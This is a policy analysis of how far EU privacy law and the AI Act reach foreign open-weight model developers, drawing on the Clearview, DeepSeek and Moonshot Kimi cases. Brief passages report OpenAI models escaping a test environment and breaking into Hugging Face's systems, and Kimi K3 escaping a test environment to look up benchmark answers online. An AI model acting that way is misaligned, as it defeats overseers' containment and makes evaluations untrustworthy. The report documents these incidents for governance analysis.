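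A country-by-country list from CEPA, a research institute in Washington, is more useful for tracing the GDPR's influence, though it doesn't cover every privacy law. It describes the laws of more than a dozen places outside the EU, including Brazil, Kenya, Sri Lanka, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, as modelled on the GDPR, inspired by it or aligned with it. IAPP's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs* also finds a strong GDPR influence in the first comprehensive privacy laws of China, India and Saudi Arabia.

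Privacy laws with similar wording can differ greatly in the protection they provide. India's law exempts the government from many of its rules and, according to CEPA, omits the principle that companies should collect no more data than they need. Indonesia's law, passed in 2022, still had no supervisory authority in mid-2025. Egypt has had a detailed law since 2020 but has hardly applied it.

Governments had a practical reason to follow Europe. The EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it considers equivalent, a status it calls adequacy. South Korea strengthened its law in 2020 and then obtained adequacy. But Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, attributes much of the GDPR's spread to persuasion. Other governments liked the European approach, and a single law covering the whole economy was easy to copy.

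Adequacy decisions give the EU leverage that it lacks over open weights. The EU can make data transfers conditional on a foreign country's law because European companies need to send the data. A developer that publishes weights abroad doesn't need the EU's permission for Europeans to download them.

In the United States, privacy law spread from California to other states without becoming national law. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in 2018, soon after the GDPR took effect, and gave residents rights to see, copy and delete their data. A software vendor's guide, *International U.S. Data Privacy Laws and Regulations You Need to Know*, lists 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, with 20 of those laws in force by July 2026. Most of the later states followed Virginia's milder 2021 law rather than California's.

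Some companies applied California's rules nationally. Microsoft announced in November 2019 that it would extend the law's core rights to customers throughout the country. Frankenreiter doubted that this would become common, but noted that companies may find it harder to distinguish residents of different states than residents of different countries.

Congress still hasn't passed a comparable federal law. Davis told NYU Law that companies' voluntary compliance with a strict foreign rule could prepare the way for one or reduce the pressure to pass it.

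### Firms with nothing in Europe

Nearly all the companies in these studies had some reason to care about European law, if only because they might want European customers later. Clearview AI, an American company, had much less reason. It copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet, including those of Europeans, and built a search engine that lets police identify people. European regulators concluded that the GDPR applied because Clearview was monitoring people in the EU.

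Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview hadn't shown that it had obeyed an order to stop collecting French residents' data and delete what it already had. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines totaled almost €96 million, but by late 2025 none of the four authorities had reported collecting any of it. Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

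Regulators can't seize a company's assets outside their territory. They can ask a foreign court to enforce their decision, but Frankenreiter notes that countries can usually refuse if the decision conflicts with their fundamental values. The Dutch authority therefore said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. Directors may want to visit Europe even if their company has no business there.

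DeepSeek had European users, which gave regulators a stronger basis for acting. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese companies behind its chatbot what personal data they collected, what they used to train the model, and whether they stored users' data in China. The companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

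South Korea's privacy regulator had more success. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February, revised its privacy policy and made the app available again in April. The regulator could demand changes after launch, as it can with any hosted service.

The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model stayed on Hugging Face throughout the Italian dispute, and Italians could still download them. This hardly mattered for one of the authority's main concerns, that data was being sent to China, because a copy of R1 on a user's own computer sends no data there. But the authority also asked about training data, and any personal information that the model had memorised would be in every copy. Blocking the app would not remove that information from the weights, and it would not remove a dangerous ability either.

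## How far European law reaches a free download

A car built in Korea reaches a European driver through several people and companies, all of whom the authorities can find. A national authority has to approve the type of car before anyone sells it, and a buyer can't register a car without proof that it matches the approved type. Customs officers can hold the car at the port, and the importer who sells it on has premises and a bank account. If the brakes are faulty, the authorities can stop further sales, and the manufacturer can use national registers to trace the owners and recall their cars.

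A company that imports a tonne or more of a solvent into the EU each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply safety data, and inspectors can stop the drums at the port or the factory gate. Nobody can recall solvent that a factory has already used, but a ban on new supplies eventually ends its use because the factory will run out.

A hosted AI service can reach European users without an importer. When someone in Lisbon types a question, a server in Virginia generates the answer, and the model stays there. The provider collects a subscription and knows roughly where its customers are, so it can comply with a European order by blocking access from Portugal the same day.

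When someone in the EU downloads a weight file, they bring the model into the EU themselves, usually without paying anyone. The developer or the hosting site can remove the download page, but only the people who hold copies can delete them. Unlike a car or a solvent, a copy doesn't wear out or get used up, and its holder can make more for the cost of disk space.

| | Who brings it in | Where authorities can stop it | Who gets paid | Can they cut off later supply? | What happens to copies or stock already inside |
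|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Importer | Type approval, port, registration | Maker and dealer | Yes | The maker can recall them |
| Chemical | Importer | Registration, port, factory | Maker and importer | Yes | Users run out |
| Hosted service | Provider, over the internet | Provider, app stores | Provider | Yes | There are none |
| Weight file | Whoever downloads it | Download page, companies offering the model | Usually nobody | Only from sites that cooperate | They keep working and can multiply |

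The AI Act borrows much of its vocabulary from the law on physical products, and that vocabulary fits AI only loosely. *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Eduverse's unofficial copy of the Act's current opening chapter, defines an importer only as someone in the Union who places a foreign "AI system" on the market, meaning an application such as a chatbot or a hiring tool. The law treats the general-purpose model inside the application separately, and the model has no importer. The duties for the model fall on its provider, normally the developer, wherever in the world it is based.

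### When a download counts as placing on the market

A provider places a model on the market by making it available in the Union for the first time. The model must be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", but it can be free, so charging nothing doesn't by itself exempt a developer from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers lists downloads as one way of placing a model on the market, along with cloud services and programming interfaces.

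A developer might still argue that its activity isn't commercial. That would be harder for a company that publishes weights to win customers for its paid services than for a group of students. A developer could also deny that its weights were ever on the Union market. Under EU law, ordinary goods sold online count as being on that market if the seller targets customers in the Union, but the AI Act's definition has no such test for models. A company that posted its weights only on a Chinese site, with instructions in Chinese, might persuade a court that it hadn't supplied them to the EU. This would be harder for a company that posted them on Hugging Face with instructions in English, unless its licence clearly excluded the EU.

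If Europeans could use Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in the days before Moonshot published the weights, Moonshot had already placed the model on the EU market and taken on a provider's duties by the time it published them.

### What providers owe, and what open-source providers are spared

The European Commission generally treats a model that can produce text, images or video as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, about what a developer needs to train a model with a billion weights. The Commission's *Article 53* page, as worded on 27 July 2026, lists the duties of a provider of such a model. The provider must write technical documentation and show it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must give companies that build applications on the model enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for obeying EU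 copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models can skip the two kinds of documentation. They qualify only if the licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, and if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The Commission's FAQ adds that the provider must not make money from the licence, a condition that isn't in Article 53.

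| Duty | Ordinary model | Exempt open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
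| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a model needs a suitable licence as well as published weights. Tencent's Hy3 probably meets the licensing condition, but Meta's Muse Spark Open probably doesn't, because of its commercial restrictions. Any custom licence, including Moonshot's, would need the same check.

The exemption also weakens one argument for a Brussels effect, that European companies building on open models push developers to disclose how they trained those models. If a model is exempt, a company building on it has no right to that information under Article 53 and can do little except choose a better-documented model.

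### The systemic-risk threshold

The law treats the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover them. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the relevant articles as they stood on 27 July 2026, gives the threshold as 10^25 training operations. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU passed that month, did not change the number. The Commission can change it without a new law, and can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's abilities or impact justify it.

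A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of weights that a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of one. DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

Training DeepSeek's 2024 model took a third of the operations needed to reach the threshold. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, also from 2024, uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. Yet DeepSeek's model did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Because the threshold is based on training computation, an efficient developer can build a stronger model and stay under it.

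Kimi K3.1 Pro could plausibly be over the threshold. A model that used 100 billion weights per token would cross it after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. Kimi's total of 2.8 trillion weights isn't enough to determine whether it crossed the threshold, because large models often use only a small share of their weights for each token.

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, it can argue that its model isn't as capable as the most advanced ones and should escape the extra duties. Open-weight developers are well placed to argue this, because the Act's test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced, and by Raschka's measure even the best open model was three months behind the best closed ones. If the Commission rejects the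 argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold.

### Duties that end at the upload

A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

These duties suit a hosted service better than open weights, where the developer has to do most of the useful work before the upload. Protecting the weights from theft is useful while they are secret but has very little point once the developer is giving them away. The developer also cannot report incidents it never hears about.

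EU legislators have acknowledged this problem in a related rule. The Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers open-source systems. The preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse. If people get round the safeguards, the provider has to respond, but only with measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. The law therefore requires less of an open-source provider after release. A regulator that wants the same protection from open and closed providers would have to require more of the open ones before release.

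### A developer with no address in Europe

A provider based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. The Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the 2024 wording of this rule. The representative checks that the provider has prepared the required paperwork, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

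Exempt open-source developers don't need a representative in the Union. So for a small Chinese or American model under a standard open licence, the AI Office may have nobody there to contact and no documents to inspect. The developer must still provide a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. If it publishes neither, the AI Office has to write to it abroad and may not get an answer.

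The importance of this gap is easy to overstate. A representative holds documents but not the developer's money, and is often a law firm or a specialist company with many clients. Having one makes a willing provider easier to supervise, but an unwilling provider can fail to appoint one, and the Commission would then have to enforce that duty abroad too. The exemption also doesn't cover systemic-risk models, which worry regulators most.

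### The powers in force since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Their developers can still write a copyright policy or a training summary, but they can't change the copies that people already have.

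Enforcement will usually begin with a letter requesting information, which must include the purpose of the request, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself. It may bring in outside experts, according to a passage of the Act's preamble on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page.

The AI Office can evaluate an open-weight model more easily than a closed one. It needs the provider's help to learn more about a closed model than an ordinary customer could. With an open model, it can download the file, test it, and even retrain it to see how quickly the refusals disappear, all without asking permission. It can't easily learn from the file which data the developer used.

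If the results are bad, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risks, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists these measures. Under the article, the AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" first and make any promises from the provider binding. A provider that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine.

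Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The limit is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €10 million could in theory owe one and a half times its annual sales, which would be ruinous if it had European bank accounts. A company without such accounts could treat the fine as Clearview has treated its privacy fines.

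### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their extra duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that hadn't published a training summary or had ignored informal questions. A company that doesn't reply can expect a second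 request, and a fine if it ignores that one.

MLex's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* says the requests went to companies worldwide, but Virkkunen would not name them. Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests. Some open-weight developers probably did, since the copyright and summary duties cover exempt models too. But no report of the requests identifies one, and the Commission has not announced any fine, restriction or recall involving an open-weight model. The AI Office has been watching one open-weight developer, DeepSeek. MLex's *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document with concerns about government surveillance, military uses and criminal misuse.

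Public attention has been on closed models instead. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents in September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, while lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents.

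The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a later count from the New York Times of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

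### An order to withdraw a published model

Suppose the AI Office tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and found that it gave dangerous help to hackers, and the Commission then asked Moonshot to withdraw it. Moonshot could take down its download page and close its hosted service to Europeans. It could also warn people and ask them to delete their copies. Large companies might well delete theirs, because few legal departments would want to defend using a model that the Commission had ordered off the market.

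Moonshot could not make anyone delete a downloaded copy. The Act defines recall only for AI systems, and it means getting the system back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer cannot do any of these things to weights on other people's computers.

The request also wouldn't bind anyone else, because Article 93 lets the Commission make such requests only of providers. To remove copies that other users had uploaded to Hugging Face, European authorities would need a different law. The most likely one is the Digital Services Act, under which a hosting site can lose its protection from liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content online. The Act's definition of illegal content is broad, but it is unclear whether it covers the weights of a withdrawn model.

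National authorities could still act against a risky application that a company in Frankfurt had built on Kimi. They could do little about the hobbyist in Lyon, because the Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

The Act would also do little about someone who retrained the model to remove its refusals and published the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who alters a model becomes its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model like DeepSeek's V3, that would be about 10^24 operations, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

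The effect of an order would also depend heavily on its date. If half of all European downloads of a model took place in the first month after release, half of the remainder in the second, and so on, an order could prevent at most half of the downloads after one month, an eighth after three months, and less than 2% after six. In October 2026 the AI Office was still investigating incidents that had begun in July. Even an early order would prevent fewer downloads than these figures, because people who already had the model could pass it on.

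The best time to act is therefore before the weights are public, but that is also when the law is least clear. The Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, which is why an OpenAI model's escape from its test environment was hard to classify. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may still cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. The duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can also arise before release, so the AI Office may learn of the model in advance. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and a developer that has released nothing could object that it isn't one yet.

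A developer that opens a hosted service in Europe before releasing the weights gives up that objection. The Commission could then ask it to hold back the weights while the AI Office tested the model. In Moonshot's case, the AI Office would have had only days for testing unless it had received a notification earlier. The request would also work only if Moonshot were willing to obey, but holding back the weights would protect people in every country.

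### Does the Act bind an absent developer?

On one reading, European law binds any developer that wants Europeans to use its model lawfully. It covers free downloads and foreign providers, and the Commission can fine a provider without waiting for an accident. Since July 2026, EU companies that build on a general-purpose model have also been able to help enforce the rules by reporting its provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A developer that hopes to sell those companies support, cloud access or a better version of its model has a reason to comply even if the Commission could never collect a fine.

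The opposite reading is that the Act has little force against a developer with nothing in Europe. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, points out that such a developer has no assets to seize, no European income to lose, and no control over copies of its model. The regime also relies on developers' own reports of, for example, how much computing power they used. According to figures Cerqueira Da Costa cites, 88% of Chinese open models are accessible in the EU, but only 12% come with basic information on their training data.

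Those figures are weaker evidence of lawbreaking than they look, because models published before August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. Cerqueira Da Costa also goes too far in placing DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi "entirely beyond the reach of the EU". DeepSeek has had an app with European users, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, runs data centres in Germany. The description fits a developer that only publishes weights.

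Both readings can be right, because the Act's wording on who has duties is broad, but when someone ignores those duties, the law on downloads is much weaker than the law on cars. A company with European customers has to take the Act seriously for all its models, including the free ones. The August requests could provide the first real test. If a company that received one has no office in Europe and never replies, the Commission can fine it but will then have to find a way to collect the money.

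## How much open-weight developers need the European market

The EU can threaten to close its market, but the threat only works on developers that earn money there or hope to. A university group that only uploads a model would lose nothing. The companies behind the leading open-weight models would lose more, because they use the free models to attract customers to their paid services.

### How a free model earns money

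Most of the income from an open-weight model comes from people who could legally run it themselves but would rather pay someone else to. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on their own machines because of the computing costs. Moonshot therefore sells chatbot subscriptions and hosted access for businesses, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*.

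Hosted access can quickly replace older ways of selling models. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own premises. In the first half of 2026, those installations brought in only 13.5% of revenue and hosted services 86.5%, or about $123 million, according to Z.AI's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Another Chinese developer, MiniMax, earned 63.4% of its revenue from its hosted platform and enterprise services, and the rest from its own apps. Both companies' losses still far exceed their revenue.

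A developer earns nothing when another company hosts its published weights, unless the licence entitles it to payment. Moonshot AI's K3 licence requires larger companies that sell access to language models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. This applies to any such company whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, even if little of that revenue comes from K3.

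| Use of Kimi K3 | Separate agreement with Moonshot? |
|---|---|
| A start-up with $5 million in yearly revenue sells access to the model | No |
| A cloud company with $50 million in yearly revenue sells access to the model | Yes |
| A bank of any size uses the model internally | No |
| A software company that doesn't sell model access builds K3 into one feature of its product | No, but a very large product must display the name "Kimi K3" |

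Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Moonshot's licence for an earlier model, K2, only required large companies to display the model's name, according to Willison (2026). Seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, most at Moonshot's own price. Moonshot has also asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for 30% of what they would earn from K3 on their clouds, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*.

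If a cloud company in Frankfurt owes Moonshot a share of its sales under one of these agreements, that debt is an asset in Europe, and a court could in principle seize it to pay a fine. European authorities did not have this option with Clearview, which had no such customers.

### Europe's share of the revenue

There appear to be no public figures for European revenue at any leading Chinese open-weight developer. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) comes closest. It reports that 60.8% of revenue, or $70.8 million, came from outside mainland China, but groups all those countries under "Rest of the World". Moonshot's overseas revenue overtook its domestic revenue in February 2026, and more than 70% of its new users after K3's launch came from outside China, according to the research firm Sacra. These figures don't separate Europe from other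 overseas markets either.

If Europe provided a quarter of MiniMax's overseas revenue, it would bring in about $17.7 million in six months, or 15% of the company's total. But MiniMax keeps about 18 cents of each dollar after paying for servers and other direct costs, so leaving Europe would cost it roughly $3.2 million in gross profit. It spent $297 million on research and development over the same period. On these figures, MiniMax would be willing to pay for lawyers, documentation and some testing to stay in Europe, but probably not for a second large training run.

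But current profits understate Europe's value to such a company. MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled in a year. Investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion in October 2026, roughly 50 times its annualised revenue in August, according to Sacra. They are paying for expected growth, and Moonshot plans to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong in early 2027. A European ban could therefore hurt its valuation much more than its current sales.

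Amazon and Meta have other businesses to protect in Europe. Meta sells advertising on Facebook and Instagram there, and the AI Act's fines depend on worldwide turnover, so a breach involving a free model could cost it money earned from advertising. Mistral is a French company, so the EU's leverage over it doesn't depend on market access.

### Who has signed the EU's codes

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of rules with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

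Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on LinkedIn, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

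None of the major Chinese developers has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia article, names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek among those that haven't.

A separate 2026 code on labelling AI-generated content helps companies comply with duties such as telling people they are talking to a machine and marking generated images. About 190 organisations had signed it by early August, including Meta but no Chinese model developer, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The only Chinese-owned signatory the article names is the computer maker Lenovo.

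| Company | Code of Practice for models (2025) | Code on labelling AI content (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Refused | Signed |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed |
| Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax | Not on the list | Not signed |

Meta's choices suggest that a company can depend heavily on Europe and still reject a commitment it dislikes. By refusing to sign the Code, Meta gave up a simpler way to prove compliance with the AI Act, but it kept its access to the market and is still bound by the Act. The same is true of the Chinese companies, and the fact that they haven't signed doesn't prove that they are ignoring the law.

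Huxiu's article suggests another reason for their absence. A Chinese developer that promotes its weights in Europe might prompt its own government to restrict their export, while one that doesn't join the codes faces closer European scrutiny. The article infers this and doesn't attribute it to the companies. If the inference is right, European commitments may create a risk in Beijing that American developers don't face.

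### European companies as customers

The EU can also influence a foreign developer through European companies that use its models. According to Huxiu, for example, Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba Cloud and built Alibaba's Qwen models into software for managing industrial products from design onwards. A company like Siemens has offices, assets and a reputation in Europe, and regulators can hold it responsible for what it sells.

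If Siemens put Qwen into a product that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as a safety component in machinery, it could make its contract with Alibaba conditional on getting the test results and training information it needed to comply. Such pressure works best when the European company is a paying customer. Siemens can threaten to take its cloud business elsewhere, but a small firm that downloads a free model has no such leverage. Moonshot provides K3 "as is", without any warranty, so a European firm that finds a fault has no obvious claim under the licence. Companies also have less reason to make demands now because the high-risk rules have been postponed to late 2027 and 2028.

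Customers will also ask mainly for what protects them. A company that sells hiring software has good reason to ask whether a model is biased, since it may be held responsible for biased results. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help someone attack a hospital, because the attacker would download the model separately and the company's product would be unaffected. Customer pressure is therefore more likely to improve documentation than to keep a dangerous ability out of the weights.

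### Europe's growing use of Chinese models

European companies may not have much bargaining power if they rely on open-weight models. Huxiu, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that more companies in Silicon Valley and Europe are using DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or GLM for some of their work. Cost is one attraction. Floxy, an Estonian company, reportedly cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek's V3.

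The other attraction of Chinese open models is independence from the United States. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models in June 2026, President Macron of France warned that an American power to switch off access overnight would hurt both European customers and the AI companies. The United States can't switch off a Chinese model that a customer has already downloaded. The economist Alicia García Herrero wrote in August that Chinese open models had never been more attractive to Europe, but that Europe couldn't depend on them.

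EU agencies are evaluating Chinese models on secure computers, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry that companies are exposing themselves to serious risks without realising it. Both reports show interest in Chinese models, but neither gives the number of European companies that use them, and a company that tries a model on a few tasks may never depend on it.

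Whether this growth strengthens or weakens the EU's bargaining position depends largely on whether European users pay the developer. If a German company buys hosted access from Z.AI, Z.AI has more to lose from a European ban. If the company runs GLM on its own servers without paying Z.AI, a ban would hurt the company, but Z.AI would lose very little revenue. Free use therefore increases the harm a ban would do in Europe without giving the developer more reason to comply with EU rules.

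### Why Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking ability

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a test of whether outside pressure can change the weights themselves. Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking before releasing its weights. Few developers have published a comparison of similar models with and without such a safeguard.

The hacking ability had grown as a side effect of other training. Moonshot AI traced it to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and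 had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Similar version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own figures. Cutting the model's hacking skills doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but this removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points the uncut version had gained over K3, or about a sixth of the gain. The released model is still much better at hacking than K3.

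Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, for instance by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

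Later tests support the claim that the model was behind closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot's principle limits open models only in relation to closed ones, so as closed models get better at hacking, it permits open models to follow a few months later.

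European pressure could have contributed to the decision. The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks, and Moonshot wants foreign customers. But Moonshot's stated reasons concern attackers and defenders, not European law, and it hasn't signed the Code of Practice. There is no direct evidence that the EU asked for the change.

American pressure is easier to find. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. That month NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presented joint British and American tests of K3, including its ability to turn known flaws into working attacks. In August K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot also had good reason to look responsible in the United States because it was seeking deals with three American cloud companies, and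 the US government could obstruct those deals.

China's government has more direct power over Moonshot. Its draft export controls would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. The draft came out a week before K3.1 Pro, probably too late to have changed the model's training, though Moonshot may have known about it in advance. Moonshot was already dismantling its offshore ownership structure to prepare for its share sale, after it became clear that Beijing wouldn't grant an exemption.

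Z.AI's behaviour suggests that Moonshot's own judgement mattered too. Both companies are subject to Chinese law and offer their models abroad, so if foreign markets or existing Chinese rules had forced Moonshot to act as it did, they should have pushed Z.AI in the same direction. Yet in its results for the first half of 2026, Z.AI presented cybersecurity as the natural next step after programming and told investors that its model had beaten two leading American models on a test of finding software flaws. The comparison is imperfect because Z.AI published those results before the draft export controls.

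The most likely explanation is that Moonshot chose a safeguard that did little harm to its business and might please several governments. K3.1 Pro still came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a public programming test, so the cuts probably drove away few customers. The case is therefore weak evidence that a foreign market could make a developer accept a more burdensome safeguard, such as delaying a release for months or removing most of the model's hacking ability.

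K3.1 Pro also weakens the argument that a second version of a model is always expensive. It is Kimi's further-trained version of K3, and Moonshot made the cuts during that later training rather than starting again. Moonshot had also trained a similar version without the cuts for comparison. A developer in that position could publish the weaker weights and sell hosted access to the stronger version, or give different governments different versions, for much less than the cost of a new model.

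### Certifying the developer's home country

All these forms of pressure depend on what the developer has to lose. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel et al., 2023) proposes putting pressure on the developer's home country instead. An international body would set minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI and certify countries whose regulators enforce them, rather than individual companies or models.

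Countries that joined the scheme would refuse to import goods whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country. They could also stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues took the idea partly from civil aviation, where an international organisation audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and countries can deny access to airlines from places with poor supervision.

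Suppose the standards required dangerous-capability tests before any release of weights, and China lost its certification because it let developers skip them. Moonshot might not care if it sold nothing in Europe. But a Chinese carmaker that used AI in its cars would lose its European customers, and would have a strong reason to ask Beijing to enforce the tests. Europe's power over physical goods would thus give it influence over Beijing, which could stop an upload when Brussels can't.

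It would also help with the weakest-link problem, because a country considering permitting releases to gain an advantage over others would have to weigh that gain against losing much of its export trade. Even a country whose developers give everything away usually has other companies that export.

The scheme would work less well on the weights themselves, because an import ban can't stop a download. Goods made with the model's help would also be hard to identify. Customs officers could find traces of a chatbot built into a car, but a gearbox that an engineer designed with Qwen looks like any other, so they would have to rely on the manufacturer's records.

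The rule could also affect European companies. If China were uncertified, Siemens would have a product with Chinese AI in its supply chain, and other members of the scheme might have to refuse that product. The scheme would therefore become harder to adopt each year as Europe uses more Chinese models.

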